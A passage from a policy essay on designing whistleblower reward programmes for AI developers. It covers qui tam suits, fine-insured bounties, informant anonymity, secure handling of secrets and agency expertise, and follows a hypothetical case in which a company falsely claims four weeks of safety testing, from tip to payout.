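Beri and Baker's office and the chip bill both leave enforcement to the government. This keeps weak cases out of court and makes it easier to protect secrets. But if officials lose interest, the informant can do nothing. Qui tam suits solve that problem but lead to more litigation. A trial could also expose details of a dangerous-capability test that even the company's critics would want to keep secret.

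A state could give informants a limited right to sue. The informant would first give the evidence to the attorney general, who might have six months to take the case. If the attorney general did nothing, the informant could continue under seal and the court could appoint a technical expert. California already lets employees sue for certain labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, with 35% going to the affected workers. A state law would avoid the constitutional dispute over federal qui tam suits.

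The economist Robin Hanson has proposed going much further, with fine-insured bounties. The law would set a fine for each offence, and whoever proved the offence in court would collect the fine as a bounty. Anyone who might commit an offence would have to carry insurance covering the fines, so there would always be money to pay the bounty. Insurers would then have a reason to watch their customers. An insurer might refuse to cover the fictional developer's new model until it had seen all four weeks of test results, without any official having to intervene. The main objection is that the bounties would give private individuals a powerful motive to spy on people, entrap them or fabricate evidence, with no public prosecutor to stop a bad case. For example, an evaluator who could collect a $600 million fine might cut a test short herself and blame her manager.

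### Can an informant stay anonymous when nine people know?

Beri and Baker, Ganz and Koch, and the chip bill's sponsors all favour anonymous reporting. In Beri and Baker's sample, only four whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it, though a sample of famous cases probably underrepresents people who stayed anonymous. An anonymous online form does little to protect a whistleblower if only nine people knew about a test and the agency then asks the company for the log of that test.

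The agency could hide its interest in that test by requesting the same records for the developer's last ten models. If nine people knew about each test, the company would have up to 90 possible informants to consider instead of nine. The agency could also send similar requests to other developers, including ones that nobody had reported. As Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model suggests, investigations without a tip make it harder to tell who reported. But they also take up staff time and burden companies that have done nothing wrong.

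The chip bill is less helpful here because it requires a formal investigation after every credible report, and a company that can see the investigation can infer that someone reported. An AI law could let the agency delay an investigation or combine it with a routine inspection, as long as the delay did not put anyone in danger.

Secrecy also has legal limits. Under the chip bill, once the department began a public proceeding, it might have to reveal identifying information about an informant to the accused company. It could also require informants to give their names before paying them. An evaluator should therefore assume that the company may eventually learn who she is.

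Ganz and Koch recommend protecting anyone an employer believes to be a whistleblower, even mistakenly, and anyone who helps a whistleblower. These protections matter a great deal in a small team. If a company dismissed an evaluator it wrongly suspected of reporting, she could challenge the dismissal. The company would therefore gain less by punishing everyone it suspected.

The three evaluators could also report together, so that none of them stood out. Under the chip bill, people who file jointly would split the award equally. Each evaluator would therefore earn three times as much by filing alone, which would give them a financial incentive to report in the more exposed way. A programme could offset some of that incentive by paying groups a higher total share, within the 30% limit.

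### How should the agency handle secrets?

LawAI suggests that if developers fear leaks, the law could protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline that can store information securely. The drawback is that an employee would have no other protected way to report if that office ignored her. Gitau and colleagues would allow disclosure to the press as a last resort, but Ganz and Koch's guide does not recommend this for American laws, because it would be unprecedented. AIWI was involved in both documents, so even advocates of strong protection have not settled on one approach to press disclosure.

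The office would become an attractive target for spies and competitors. *Certified Safe* recommends limiting how many of a regulator's staff can see a model's weights, and making staff wait before they take a job at a developer. A waiting period protects trade secrets but would make it harder to recruit the few people who understand the evidence.

In most cases the office would not need the dangerous material. The evaluator could report the published sentence, the dates of the test, the location of the run log and the names of people who knew. Investigators could then obtain the log from the company, with the test questions and the model's answers removed. Reporting without copying files would also reduce her legal risk. The chip bill would normally deny an award for information obtained by breaking criminal law, and an employee who copied files without permission might worry about computer-crime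 laws.

However, an informant who takes no documents must trust the company not to destroy them. Ranbaxy's employees fabricated records overnight, according to Thakur, and Eckard alleged that GSK's staff destroyed audit reports. The agency should therefore order the company to preserve its records before asking questions about them. The law could also specify what an informant may copy, such as timestamps and messages about the length of a test, but not model weights or instructions for making a weapon.

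### Who could judge a tip?

Ganz and Koch say that any agency receiving AI reports needs its own technical experts or ready access to outside ones. LawAI suggested BIS as a natural choice if it kept its role of collecting information from frontier developers. Anthropic's draft bill would also give the Commerce Department a central role. Baker Botts says that outside evaluators would register with the department and report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. A state attorney general would have less technical knowledge but would be less likely to depend on the developer's products.

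Experts would be expensive wherever they worked, because frontier developers pay high salaries. An agency could hire outside specialists for individual cases, but many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer or hope to do so.

Sorting tips requires less expertise. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to handle tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would cover far fewer companies, but might still receive many complaints from people who disliked a chatbot's answer. If tipsters had to fill in a form with the false sentence, its date and the record that disproves it, junior staff could set most of these complaints aside.

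Deadlines would help informants trust the office. The EU's whistleblower directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch favour similar deadlines because people who expect no action are less likely to report. But an office with too few experts could meet a deadline by rejecting complicated tips, so it would also need to publish how many it rejected and why.

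### Must employees tell the company first?

In the four-week example, two months pass between the early internal use and the system card's publication, so a prompt internal complaint would let the company correct the text before it misled anyone. Requiring internal reports would always give the company that chance, but would also give a dishonest company time to identify the informant and alter its records.

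The SEC's compromise of making internal reporting optional and holding the informant's place in line for 120 days seems better. Ganz and Koch would also require developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, ideally controlled by the board, and send the informant monthly updates. AIWI runs a separate service, Third Opinion, that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An evaluator could use it to ask whether a missing test mattered before deciding whether to report.

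The law would have to protect people from the moment they first complain internally. The chip bill may not, because it bans retaliation for reports to an employer but defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. A similar definition led to the gap in Dodd-Frank protection that *Digital Realty* confirmed.

Rewards could also discourage early complaints. If the programme paid only for false published statements, an evaluator could earn millions by waiting for a false system card to be published, but nothing by persuading the company to correct it first. Paying for reports of the early internal use, which probably also violates SB 53, would reduce this problem. The agency could also pay a smaller fixed sum when an internal report led to a correction that the company later confirmed.

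### The four-week example from tip to payment

Suppose California adds a whistleblower reward to SB 53. The attorney general's office runs the programme with a small technical unit and a standing fund. The office pays an informant 30% of the fine or $10 million, whichever is higher, once it has formally found that a large developer made a materially false safety statement and any appeal has failed. The company must repay the award on top of its fine. Evaluators can claim the reward, internal reporting is optional, and only the state can bring a case.

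| Date | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2027 | The company starts using the model internally after three days of testing | The evaluators assume that another team will finish the test |
| 10 March | One evaluator complains through the internal channel and gets no answer | Managers guess who complained |
| 4 May | The system card repeats the four-week claim | The company words the claim too vaguely to be false |
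| 20 June | The evaluator reports to the state through a lawyer, within 120 days of her complaint | She decides that the risk to her job and shares is too great |
| 19 August | The technical unit finishes its 60-day review and judges the tip credible | Nobody in the unit understands the evidence |
| September | The state orders the company to preserve its records and requests logs for its last ten models | The company has already deleted some of them |
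| December | The log shows that testing stopped on the third day | The company produces results from another team |
| 2028 | The state formally finds that the company made a materially false statement, and the company appeals | The state accepts a corrected system card and drops the case |
| June 2029 | The appeal fails, and the fund pays the evaluator $10 million | The company goes bankrupt and cannot repay the fund |

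The $10 million would be worth about $8.3 million to the evaluator when she reported, because she would have to wait two years for it. If her expected loss were $3 million and she cared only about money, she would need at least a 36% chance of payment.

The formal finding in 2028 is the step most likely to fail. By then the state would have the log and could easily prove that the test was short, but it would still have to show that the difference was material and that the company had not acted reasonably and in good faith. The company would probably argue that three days were enough for this model and that no one had been harmed. It might also offer to correct the system card at once if the state closed the case without a finding. An attorney general with a small technical unit and many more urgent cases could reasonably accept, and the evaluator would get nothing. To prevent this, the law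 could require payment whenever a company corrected a false safety statement because of a tip, but legislators would have to accept paying informants when the state had never proved a violation.
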